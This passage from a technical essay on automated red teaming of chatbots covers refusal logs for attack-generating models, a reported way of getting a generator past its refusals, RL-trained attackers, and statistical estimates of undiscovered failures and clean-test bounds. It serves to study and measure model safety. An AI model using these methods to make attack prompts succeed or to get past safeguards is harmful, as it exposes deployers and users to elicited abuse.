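Training can also encourage the generator to substitute a harmless question for an attack. Padmakumar and colleagues rewarded their generator with 1 for a successful attack, 0 for a properly formatted attack that failed and −0.2 for output that their program couldn't read. An open refusal would normally earn −0.2 and a harmless question in the right format would earn 0, so the reward favours the harmless question for any goal on which the generator never succeeds. Nothing in their results shows that this happened, and wherever success is possible, the much larger reward for it favours attempting the attack.

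### What a refusal log has to record

To correct for refusals, a developer has to count them accurately. A common method is to search for refusal phrases, as was done for the original GCG success rates. The phrase list in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) even includes "never" and "is not". These lists were designed for a target's responses and work worse on a generator's prompts. "Why is my parcel never on time?" would count as a refusal to write a prompt, and a harmless question without any of the phrases would count as an attack. *HarmAug* used a phrase search to get its 13%, so the true share of usable instructions could be higher or lower.

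Missing a modest share of refusals can undo much of the correction. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) compared several refusal detectors. A rule-based detector found 78% of refusals, and 95% of the outputs it flagged were refusals. The language model Mistral-7B found 98%, and 93% of its flags were correct. Suppose the bank's developer uses a detector that finds 78% of refusals of every kind and raises no false alarms. The developer would measure a refusal rate of 70% for slurs instead of 90%, and so would count each success with a slur 3.4 times instead of ten. The corrected estimate would be 6.1%, about half the true rate. With a detector that finds 98% of refusals, it would be 10.7%.

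Technical faults can also be mistaken for refusals. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four models each make 100 attempts to break into a deliberately insecure server. An earlier draft reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4. When Erdem audited the full logs, all 91 supposed refusals were error messages from an overloaded service, which had cut short 39 of Claude's runs.

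The same study shows how a test program can hide real refusals. If a model refused in one of the first two steps, the program asked it again. Erdem therefore claims only that no model refused again on the second request, not that the models never refused. In the selection formula, r should be the chance that the generator still refuses after all the allowed retries, and the developer has to apply the same number of retries to every kind of attack.

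A useful log keeps the original request, the raw output, any error code and every retry. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* does part of this by separating refusals issued by the service from those in the model's own words. To detect substitution and drift, the log must also record whether each prompt pursues the goal the developer requested, judged without knowledge of the target's response.

The generator's version belongs in the log as well. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared successive releases from four families of models. The newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer standard refusals than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model gave more. These were responses to harmful prompts, but how often a generator refuses to write attacks could also change between releases. A developer who repeats last year's test with an updated generator might then get a different success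 rate even though the target hasn't changed.

### Whether a refusal is evidence about the prompt

In this example, the list of refused requests is the best guide to where the remaining failures are. Of every 380 requests that the bank's generator refuses, 180 are for slurs, so a refusal raises the probability that the developer had asked for slurs from 20% to 47%. If the generator had written the missing prompts, 23% of them would have drawn an insult, compared with 5.2% of those it did write.

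*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence based on the same idea. After the target model answers a prompt, a second model reads only the answer and infers a request that could have led to it. If the target refuses this inferred request, the system treats the original prompt as harmful and withholds the answer. The answer usually reveals the purpose of a disguised prompt, and the target can recognise a harmful request more easily when it is plainly worded. When a language model had repeatedly rewritten the attack prompts, the defence raised the share that failed on Vicuna-13B from 8% to 94%.

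Here the target model refuses, not the generator, but the errors are still instructive. Many prompts can lead to the same answer, and Wang and colleagues tell the second model to choose the most harmful one. A refusal is therefore evidence about the inferred request, which may be quite different from what the user typed. When the system acted on every inferred request, the average quality of Vicuna's answers to ordinary questions fell from 6.80 to 6.11 out of 10, partly because the system turned away harmless users. Ignoring any inferred request that made the original answer too improbable raised the score to 6.34. This check uses the elicitation probability, p(y|x), to test whether the inferred prompt could plausibly have produced the original answer.

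A refusal isn't evidence that the requested prompt doesn't exist, because the generator hasn't searched for it. A search that fails after a million attempts provides at least some evidence that successful prompts are rare. In the *HarmAug* experiment, the model wrote 13% of the requested instructions at first and 97% once the researchers had found a way around its refusals, so it had been able to write most of the instructions it refused. Both figures rely on the phrase search, but the gap is far too wide for counting errors to explain.

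Refusals are even less informative in inverse generation, because the request names the target output. When the owner of the shop's chatbot asks for a prompt that would make it insult a customer, the generator may decline because insults are harmful. But the most effective prompt is the innocent comedy scene, which the same generator might write if the request didn't mention the insult. The generator may therefore refuse because of the output y even when the prompt x contains nothing objectionable.

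If the chance of refusal depends only on the target output, refusals don't change the relative proportions of the prompts for any output that the generator accepts. For outputs that it always refuses, the sample contains no prompts at all, not even harmless-looking ones. That loss matters most to developers studying accidental failures, in which an ordinary request leads to a harmful response.

### What each remedy changes

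Replacing a generator that refuses also changes the prior over prompts. A base model seldom refuses, and a reverse language model isn't given a request it could refuse, but both get their prior from documents rather than from testers. Base models also follow a stated goal less reliably, so the developer may get fewer refusals but more prompts that don't fit the goal.

In a small comparison, *HarmAug* trained guard models on harmful instructions written by different models, using the same method to get around refusals each time. Guards trained on the output of Llama-3.1 8B and of its base version had almost identical F1 scores, which account for both missed harm and false alarms, at 0.7345 and 0.7348. But this isn't evidence that the two collections cover the tester distribution equally well, because collections containing different attacks can train equally good guards.

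A generator trained specifically for red teaming reproduces patterns from its training examples. Owiredu-Ashley's attacker learned from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and from examples written by GPT-4o mini. The five goals in the pilot came from the same benchmarks, so the test doesn't show how the attacker would do on goals outside them. GPT-4o mini is also safety-trained. If it refused to write some examples, they would be missing from the attacker's training data, and a log of the attacker's own refusals wouldn't show that.

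Padmakumar and colleagues instead started from a safety-trained model, Qwen3-8B, and trained it with reinforcement learning to attack a list of goals. Its success rate on those goals rose from 34% to 85%. On goals it had not trained on, the same version's success rate rose only from 21% to 29%, and the best version reached 38%. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because a language model judged the first set, while fixed detection programs judged the second. Still, training seems to help most with goals the developer already had in mind. For some unfamiliar goals, success peaked early in training and then declined, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting.

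The successful attacks also became slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from fewer refusals, since Qwen3-8B already wrote some effective attacks without training. A higher success rate alone doesn't show whether the generator refuses less often or writes better attacks. The distinction matters for coverage because fewer refusals add kinds of attack that were missing, whereas better writing may only improve the kinds the generator already produced.

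Using several generators works well if they refuse different requests. Suppose three generators each refuse 90% of requests for slurs. At least one of them will write a given message 27% of the time if their refusals are independent, but only 10% of the time if they all refuse the same requests. The agreement between guard models and the high refusal rates for violent crime across many chat models suggest that the real figure is closer to 10%. Shared refusals would also bias capture–recapture estimates, which use the overlap between generators to infer what all of them missed.

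Pooling creates another imbalance when one generator complies and the rest don't. If one generator writes every slur message requested of it and another writes one in ten, the first supplies 91% of the slurs in the combined set. The most sensitive part of the test would then depend almost entirely on one model's style. Rahman and colleagues were in this position with the Qwen-3 family, and they warn that their results may not carry over to other attackers. They would like restricted-access facilities where researchers can test advanced models, so that the field doesn't depend on whichever public model complies.

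Human testers can write the prompts that a generator refuses to write. The developer can find the refused requests in the refusal log, so the testers need to write only the missing prompts. If the bank's testers wrote the 180 slur messages that the generator refused, the 95% range for the chatbot's failure rate would shrink from 6–18% to about 10–14%, nearly as narrow as if the generator had refused nothing.

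## Estimating how many failures were missed

A refusal log lists only the prompts that a developer asked for, so it leaves out attacks that nobody thought to request and attacks that the generator could have written but by chance did not. The failures already found give some information about what was missed. The generator probably has few new kinds of attack left to write if nearly every new success repeats a familiar kind, but if many kinds have turned up only once, others just as rare have probably been missed.

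### Counting the kinds seen once

Suppose a developer samples 400 successful prompts from a generator and sorts them into 90 kinds. Of these, 36 kinds appear once, 20 appear twice and 12 appear three times. The *missing mass* is the probability that the generator's next successful prompt will belong to a kind outside the 90. I. J. Good published a simple estimate of it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

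missing mass ≈ s / n

Here s is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of draws. The estimate is 36/400, or 9%.

To see why this works, imagine setting aside one of the 400 prompts at random and comparing it with the other 399. It belongs to a new kind only if its kind appears once in the whole sample, which is true of 36 prompts in 400. If the draws are independent, the prompt set aside is no different from a fresh one, so about 9% of fresh prompts should be new as well. In symbols, if kind k has probability p_k:

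E[s/n] = Σ p_k × (1 − p_k)^(n−1)

E[missing mass] = Σ p_k × (1 − p_k)^n

The two sums are almost equal, and the first is never smaller. The estimate still varies by chance from sample to sample. The variance of the difference between s and n times the missing mass is roughly the number of kinds seen once plus twice the number seen twice. Here that is 76, which gives a 95% range of about 5% to 13% for the missing mass.

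The 9% is a share of successful prompts. If the 400 successes came from 1,000 prompts, the chance that the generator's next prompt is a success of a new kind is 36/1,000, or 3.6%.

The estimate also applies only to the generator that produced the sample. Lee and colleagues' collapsed attacker wrote 1,024 almost identical prompts. If they are all sorted into one kind, no kind appears only once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. That is correct for an attacker that will keep writing the same prompt, but it doesn't measure what human testers would find. Similarly, by the selection formula, a kind that the generator always refuses to write makes up none of its output and adds nothing to its missing mass. To estimate the missing mass of the tester distribution, the developer has to apply the missing-mass formula to the testers' own attempts.

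### How many new kinds a larger sample would contain

A missing mass of 9% could consist of a hundred unseen kinds or ten thousand much rarer ones. In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) distinguishes between the missing mass, the total number of kinds, and the number of new kinds that a further sample of a given size would contain. In the 1940s, after trapping butterflies in British Malaya for two years, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find on a return trip.

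The Good–Toulmin estimator answers Corbet's question for short trips. Write φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ for the number of kinds seen once, twice and three times, and r for the size of the further sample relative to the first. Then:

new kinds ≈ r × φ₁ − r² × φ₂ + r³ × φ₃ − …

For another 100 successful prompts, r is 0.25 and the first three terms are 9, −1.25 and 0.19, so the developer should expect about eight new kinds. For another 1,200, r is 3 and the terms are 108, −180 and 324. The estimate then depends on small chance variations in the counts, and Eriksson calls it unusable at that range. Other estimators can predict further ahead, but without extra assumptions the range of useful prediction grows only with the logarithm of the first sample's size.

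To predict beyond that, researchers assume that the number of kinds grows as a power of the sample size. Eriksson estimates the power as the share of observed kinds that were seen only once, here 36/90, or 0.4. A sample ten times as large would then contain about 226 kinds, 136 of them new. Under this assumption the number of kinds never stops growing, so it gives no finite estimate of how many failures remain.

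### The same formula for machines and for users

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods to software testing. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. *STADS* treats each input as an insect caught by an ecologist in a rainforest, because the fuzzer and the ecologist both sample from a large population in which most species are rare. A second program assigns each input to a species, for example by recording the path it takes through the code or the memory error it causes.

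Before Böhme's work, a security researcher who had run a fuzzer for a week had no statistical way to decide whether to run it for another. Böhme uses the Good–Turing estimate as the probability that the next input will reveal a new species. His central hypothesis is that the rare species already found provide information about those not yet found. To test this, he ran the fuzzer AFL on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate with more inputs.

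Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same formula to software users. Each draw is a user of a trial version encountering a defect, and each distinct defect is a kind. They point out that a bug's frequency depends on how the machine generates inputs when the sample comes from a fuzzer, but on how people use the software when it comes from users. A defect on the sign-in screen therefore carries more weight than ten defects behind an obscure menu.

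The same applies to chatbots. If the 400 failures came from customers, the 9% would be the share of customers' failures that belong to unseen kinds, but if they came from a generator, it would be the share of the generator's successful prompts that do.

The bound depends on two main assumptions. The draws must be independent samples from the user population, and the data must record every time a user meets a defect. A public bug tracker usually has one entry per bug, however many people ran into it. In such data, every bug would appear to have been seen only once, so the estimate would be close to 100%. A red team makes the same mistake if it deletes near-duplicates before counting.

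The estimate s/n exceeds the true missing mass only on average, so "upper bound" also overstates what it guarantees. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated 20 equally common defects. With 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average missing mass was 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as large as the true value in only 53% of samples. With 100 encounters, that rose to 89%. A developer who wants a bound that holds 95% of the time has to add a margin for chance. The simulations also satisfied the method's assumptions by design, and the paper includes no test on real users.

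Some defects hide others, as when a crash at sign-in stops users from reaching a faulty menu. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that the estimate already covers these hidden defects, since the menu can't affect more users than the crash that hides it. This argument holds if the crash is undiscovered. If the developer knows about the crash and fixes it, users may reach a faulty menu that nobody could have reported before. The estimate doesn't cover that menu because it applies to the software as it is now. Retraining a chatbot can change its responses to many prompts at once, so a developer needs a new sample after each repair.

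### Searches that learn as they go

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that draws are independent and come from the same distribution. An adaptive search breaks this assumption because its earlier results affect which prompts it tries next.

The estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose an attacker finds that comedy scenes work, writes 200 of them, and then writes 200 baiting messages. No kind appears only once, so the estimate is zero, even though the attacker may be about to move on to something new. An attacker rewarded for differing from its earlier attempts avoids repeating itself, so many kinds appear only once, and the estimate is too high for a generator that samples without that reward.

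The fuzzer AFL is adaptive too, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Böhme's estimates still worked, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that they would work for red teaming. The estimates improved as fuzzing runs got longer, and those runs can use millions of inputs, whereas a red team may have only a few hundred successes to count.

A developer can avoid most of the problem by fixing the generator's weights, instructions and temperature after training ends, then drawing a new sample without feedback and using only that sample for the estimate. The estimate then describes the trained generator. Keeping only the best of 25 prompts for each target would bias the sample again, because it favours prompts that are more likely to produce the target.

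Prompts can also depend on each other without any learning. If a generator writes ten attacks in one response, it may avoid repetition within the list or produce ten versions of one idea. Eriksson describes the same difficulty with butterflies, which live in clusters, and treats each day's catch as the independent unit. A developer can likewise treat each list as one draw. If s is the number of kinds that appear in only one list and n is the number of lists, s/n estimates the average number of new kinds in the next list.

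### The choice of kinds

Like recall, the estimate depends on how the developer groups the prompts. The estimated missing mass is close to 100% if every distinct wording counts as its own kind, because nearly all kinds then appear only once, and it is zero if all insults count as a single kind.

In software testing, a program can identify the kind of failure consistently, for instance by the line of code where a crash occurred. Red teams have no such marker for text, so they rely on annotators or another model, and labelling errors inflate the estimate. If an annotator wrongly assigns a new kind to 2% of the 400 prompts, eight of the 36 kinds seen once are mistakes, and the estimate should have been 7% instead of 9%. A fixed list of categories makes the estimate too low, because annotators have to put a new kind of attack in the nearest existing category.

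A prompt may also belong to several kinds, such as one that combines a false claim of authority with a fictional setting. Böhme uses one model for inputs that belong to exactly one species and another for inputs that can belong to several. In the second model, s/n estimates the number of new techniques in the next prompt, which is at least as high as the chance that the prompt contains any new technique.

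### What the overlap between two generators shows

Capture–recapture estimates the total number of kinds from the overlap between two samples. Ecologists use it to count animals, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults a group of inspectors missed. Suppose one generator finds 60 kinds of failure, another finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second generator found half of the first one's kinds. If it also found half of all the kinds that exist, the total is:

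N ≈ (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

The two generators found 80 kinds of failure between them, so about 20 of the estimated 100 remain unseen. Chance alone could make the estimated total too high or too low by about 15.

The calculation assumes that finding a kind of failure with one generator doesn't change the chance of finding it with the other. Shared refusals violate this assumption. Suppose there are another 40 kinds that both generators refuse or never write. The counts are still 60, 50 and 30, so the estimate stays at 100, but the true total is 140 and 60 kinds remain unseen instead of 20.

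The estimate can be far too low even if neither generator refuses anything. Suppose 50 easy kinds of failure each have a 90% chance of being in a generator's output, and 50 hard kinds each have a 10% chance. Each generator will find about 50 kinds, of which about 41 will be shared. The formula gives a total of 61, and since the generators found 59 between them, only two seem to be missing, when 41 actually are. A large overlap lowers the formula's estimate, even when the generators overlap because some failures are easy to find rather than because they found nearly everything.

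If two generators specialise in different attacks, the estimate will instead be too high. For example, a generator that writes only single messages and one that writes only long conversations will find few of the same kinds of failure. Using human testers as one of the two sources should reduce the effect of shared refusals, though the same failures may still be easy for both people and generators to find.

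Even an accurate total has limited use. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas object to such estimates because they count faults without measuring how many users each one affects. Twenty unseen kinds of failure could account for most of the testers' attempts or almost none.

### Extrapolating from the strongest prompts

Counting kinds of failure only works if testing has produced some failures. But a prompt that has never produced a failure still has some probability of producing one, called its elicitation probability, and the developer can compare these probabilities across prompts. Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger set of queries.

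Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in a thousand has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Making the prompt ten times rarer changes the exponent from −6 to −4, which is two thirds as large. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 will reach about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will reach about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%.

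To fit this pattern, the researchers give each prompt an elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log p(y|x))

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For high scores, they assume that:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the score that about one prompt in n should exceed. Inverting the first formula converts that score back into a probability.

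The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under broad conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three types. For one type, the Gumbel, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line at high values. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel by analogy with how language models improve with training, so the line is an assumption that they check by experiment.

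Their main test covered requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, the helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries, and the researchers removed any that contained the key word of the answer, since an attacker wouldn't know it yet. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the strongest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

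The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by 2.4 orders and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders on average. Errors fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders in larger tests with 1,000 queries.

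Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability were more accurate. They were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six, while the simpler method was off by 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude.

These tests measured the probability of a specific sentence or keyword. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses to each query and searched them for the keyword. The forecast predicted 75% of the cases where no query in the small test worked more than half the time but one in the larger set did. Sampling so many responses is expensive, and an answer that contains the keyword may still be useless to an attacker.

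They also tried to predict whether many queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku or fewer from the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet would find the stronger prompt for the same cost. The forecasts were correct in 63% of 223 settings, only slightly better than the 54% from always choosing the more frequent winner. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were correct 79% of the time.

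These forecasts all cover more queries from the same generator with the same instruction. Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts for a different set of people or for attackers who adapt to the model's responses. They also note that a small test may not reach the extreme tail. In the shop example, 100 customer messages have a 37% chance of including no comedy scene. The strongest prompts would then be baiting messages with an elicitation probability of 2%, and their scores would not reveal that another prompt works 90% of the time.

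### Probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a model gives a particular output on inputs drawn from a distribution p that they can write down exactly. One of their two approaches, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution q, in which the output is more common, then weights each input x by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the change.

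For the shop's chatbot, a generator could write the three kinds of prompt equally often. Each comedy scene would get a weight of 0.03, each baiting message 0.27 and each parcel question 2.7. The average weighted rate of insults is then:

(0.03 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.02 + 2.7 × 0.001) / 3 = 0.0117

This is the true rate for ordinary use. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can serve as an estimator in this way if the researcher can compute the weights, which requires the generator's probability for each prompt and the prior, p(x). If the generator never writes baiting messages, the estimate falls to 0.0099.

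Wu and Hilton tried two versions of importance sampling. The first calculates which tokens tend to raise the model's score for the target output and samples them more often, while still choosing each token independently. The second adapts the gradient-based attack GCG into a sampler. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, and spends more time on inputs that score highly.

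Their other approach, activation extrapolation, needs no input that triggers the target output. Quadratic Logit Decomposition runs the model on random inputs, records its internal activations just before the output, and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part. A sample of 65,536 inputs gives over four billion combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target. The estimate is correct if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other. A simpler baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

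The researchers tested these methods on models with one, two and four layers. They used eight input distributions, including random English words, Spanish tokens and pieces of Python code, with tokens drawn independently. Each target was a single token that the model ranks first on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then limited each method to roughly 65,000. The table converts the average squared errors into the typical factor by which an estimate was wrong.

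| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, and its random-walk version did best on the largest model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. Before scoring, the researchers adjusted each method's estimates using other tokens with known probabilities. A developer looking for an unknown failure wouldn't have those probabilities, so the errors could be larger.

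Activation extrapolation could still be useful for failures that no search can find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Activation extrapolation falls far short of this. Its accuracy improved with many more samples but levelled off below that of importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption caused the remaining error.

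The results concern single tokens and artificial inputs. Customers and testers don't write random English words in a row, and Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the failures people worry about usually involve long responses. They suggest using a separate generative model as the input distribution, but the estimate would then depend on how well that model represents real users.

### Rare responses to one prompt

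Another method addresses longer responses by fixing the prompt and estimating how often the model gives a rare response to it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, define a target distribution over responses y to a prompt x:

σ(y|x) = p(y|x) × φ(y) / Z(x)

The function φ scores each complete response. If φ is 1 for an insult and 0 for anything else, σ is the distribution of the chatbot's insults, and Z(x) is the probability that the prompt x elicits an insult. Z(x) is therefore the prompt's elicitation probability for a target given as a written description.

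The method generates many responses in parallel. After each token, it copies the partial responses that look likely to end in an insult and drops some of the others. A learned *twist function* makes this prediction because φ can score only finished responses. Each copy has a weight that corrects for the selection, so the estimate of Z is correct on average even if the twist function is poor, though individual estimates then vary more.

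The method also bounds the logarithm of Z from above and below. The lower bound is the average logarithm of the estimates from ordinary runs. The upper bound is the same average over runs in which the researchers place one true sample from σ among the parallel responses and keep it through every round of copying. The two bounds get closer as the number of responses grows, and the gap between them limits how far the method's samples can be from σ. Because both bounds are averages over many runs, the estimate from a single run can fall on the wrong side of the true value.

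A developer needs the upper bound to show that a failure is rare, but computing it requires a genuine example of the failure. If the chatbot insults the customer in one of every million responses to a given prompt, a developer using plain sampling would need about a million responses to get one insult. A developer who has never seen the failure has only the lower bound, which can't rule out a higher probability.

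Z(x) describes only one prompt, so to get a failure rate for customers or testers, the developer would have to estimate Z for many prompts and weight each by how often those people send it. The method could, however, reduce the compute needed for forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, which require elicitation probabilities for whole responses. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to reduce it.

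Samples of rare bad responses can also help fix the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers a bad response's probability only when the model produces it, which happens less often as training succeeds. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, therefore train a second model to keep finding bad responses while the first learns to avoid them. Because they want the second model to cover many kinds of bad response, they train it with forward KL, which penalises it for leaving out any part of the target distribution.

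A small test used the model DistilGPT2, the single prompt "This man is a" and responses of at most two tokens. These limits made it possible to calculate the total probability of responses containing words from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly, then made little further progress. The new method kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. In general, the method draws its prompts from a fixed dataset, so it searches for rare responses only to prompts the developer already has.

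## What a test that finds nothing can show

Suppose a developer sends 520 generated prompts to a chatbot and none elicits a failure. With no failures to sort into kinds, the developer can't estimate the missing mass. The result still limits how high the failure rate can be, but its value as evidence of safety depends on how likely the test was to find a failure if the chatbot had one.

### The highest failure rate that fits a clean result

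If each prompt independently has probability p of eliciting a failure, n prompts all come back clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 520 prompts the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. At any higher rate, the developer would have seen a clean result less than 5% of the time. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The largest of eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and a clean result on that many would give a bound of 0.14%.

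The bound applies only to the distribution the prompts came from. Suppose a generator writes 520 parcel questions for the shop's chatbot, which insults the customer after one such question in 1,000. The test has a 59% chance of finding no insults, and the bound of 0.57% is then correct for parcel questions. But human testers, who mostly send baiting messages, would get an insult on 6.1% of their attempts, more than ten times the bound.

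The bound is also higher if the judge misses failures. If it misses one in five, 520 prompts without a flagged response give a bound of 0.72% on the true rate. The bound is a rate per prompt, so a persistent attacker can still be likely to succeed. At a failure rate of 0.57%, someone who makes 500 independent attempts has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

### How much a clean result should change the odds

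Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, asks how far a clean result should shift belief between two hypotheses. One is that the model is unsafe, and the other is that its risk is acceptable. Write q₁ for the probability that one run of the test finds harm in an unsafe model, and q₀ for the probability that it finds harm in an acceptable one. After n independent runs that find nothing, the likelihood ratio is:

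Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

The developer multiplies the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by Λ. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, Λ for one clean run is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. A developer who began with even odds should then put the probability that the model is unsafe at 10%.

Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds. The rates in the table are illustrative and do not describe any published test.

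| Test with a clean result | q₁ | q₀ | Evidence | Odds of an unsafe model fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts, fairly common harm | 0.01 | 0.005 | 3.78 bits | 14 |
| 520 prompts, rarer harm | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.38 bits | 1.3 |
| One attack campaign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| Five attack campaigns | 0.9 | 0.85 | 2.92 bits | 7.6 |

Both kinds of campaign would have a 90% attack success rate on unsafe models, but five runs of the second kind that find no harm are weaker evidence that a model is acceptable than one such run of the first. The second kind also finds harm in 85% of acceptable models, so it finds none almost as rarely in an acceptable model as in an unsafe one.

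The first two rows show why Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless. A clean run of 520 prompts is good evidence that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%. If both rates are a tenth as high, the same result is very weak evidence, and the developer would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match one campaign of the first kind.

How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, a developer who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe should release it only when those odds have fallen to one in 100. Three clean campaigns of the first kind would be enough, as would 9,204 clean prompts for the rarer harm. A harm rate of one in 10,000 would require 92,097 clean prompts.

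### What counts as one trial

The formula raises the ratio to the power n, so overcounting the trials can make weak evidence look overwhelming. An attacker who sends 100 messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial. If the attacker starts with an approach that can't work on this target, most of the later messages may repeat the same mistake. Kaur counts a second trial only when someone repeats the campaign from the start with a different operator or random seed, and with no information from the first.

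Suppose ten campaigns of 52 messages each find nothing. Counting the messages as independent prompts would give an upper bound of 0.57% on the probability that a prompt succeeds, while counting the campaigns gives an upper bound of 26% on the probability that a campaign succeeds.

Training an investigator model raises the same problem. Some of the training runs by Burzyński and colleagues produced successful attacks on Gemma, and others produced none. If a developer sampled a thousand prompts from one unsuccessful run and found no failures, every prompt would have come from an investigator that never learned to attack the target. To learn how often the whole procedure finds a failure, the developer has to train the investigator several times.

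Prompts can also be related when nobody adapts them. Twenty-five rewordings of one request will often succeed or fail together, and so may 25 prompts that an investigator writes for one target output. Survey statisticians correct for such groups with the design effect:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With 25 prompts per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 520 prompts give an effective sample size of about 153.

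Entering 153 in the formula gives an upper bound of 1.9%. Kaur treats this as a rough shortcut and recommends modelling the dependence directly, such as with a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group. For these figures, that model gives a bound of about 1.2%, still twice the bound for independent prompts.

In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported sampling five responses to each of 328 prompts and finding that four prompts had produced a response worse than a reference refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Users receive individual responses, but readers cannot calculate the rate per response because the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled.

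### Extending the bound to other prompts

Even if a generator's prompts produce no failures, the developer can't put an upper bound on the failure rate for human testers, however many prompts it runs, without assuming some connection between the two distributions of prompts. Kaur argues that all the failures could lie in a region that the generator almost never reaches and the testers reach constantly. The parcel questions were an example.

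One possible *linking assumption* is that the testers are never more than c times as likely as the generator to write any given prompt. Write g(x) for the generator's distribution and t(x) for the testers'. If t(x) ≤ c × g(x) for every prompt x, then:

Σ t(x) × p(y|x) ≤ c × Σ g(x) × p(y|x)

The testers' failure rate is therefore at most c times the generator's. Suppose the shop's owner repairs the chatbot and tests it with 520 prompts in the old posterior proportions, of which 15.4% are baiting messages. The testers send baiting messages 80% of the time, or 5.2 times as often, and neither of the other two prompts has a higher ratio, so c is 5.2. If the test finds no failures, the generator's failure rate is at most 0.57%, and the testers' is at most 5.2 times that, or 3.0%. If the generator wrote no baiting messages, no value of c would satisfy the assumption and the test would give no bound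 on the testers' failure rate.

In practice each kind contains many different messages, and the owner would also have to assume that the generator's baiting messages work as well as the testers'. The owner can't justify either assumption by showing that the test prompts resemble ordinary queries.

The assumption also has to cover the success criteria and the attacker's conditions in Chouldechova and colleagues' threat model. If an attacker limited to ten messages finds nothing, that is weak evidence that one who can send a thousand would also find nothing, even if both pursue the same goals.

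### How refusals weaken a clean result

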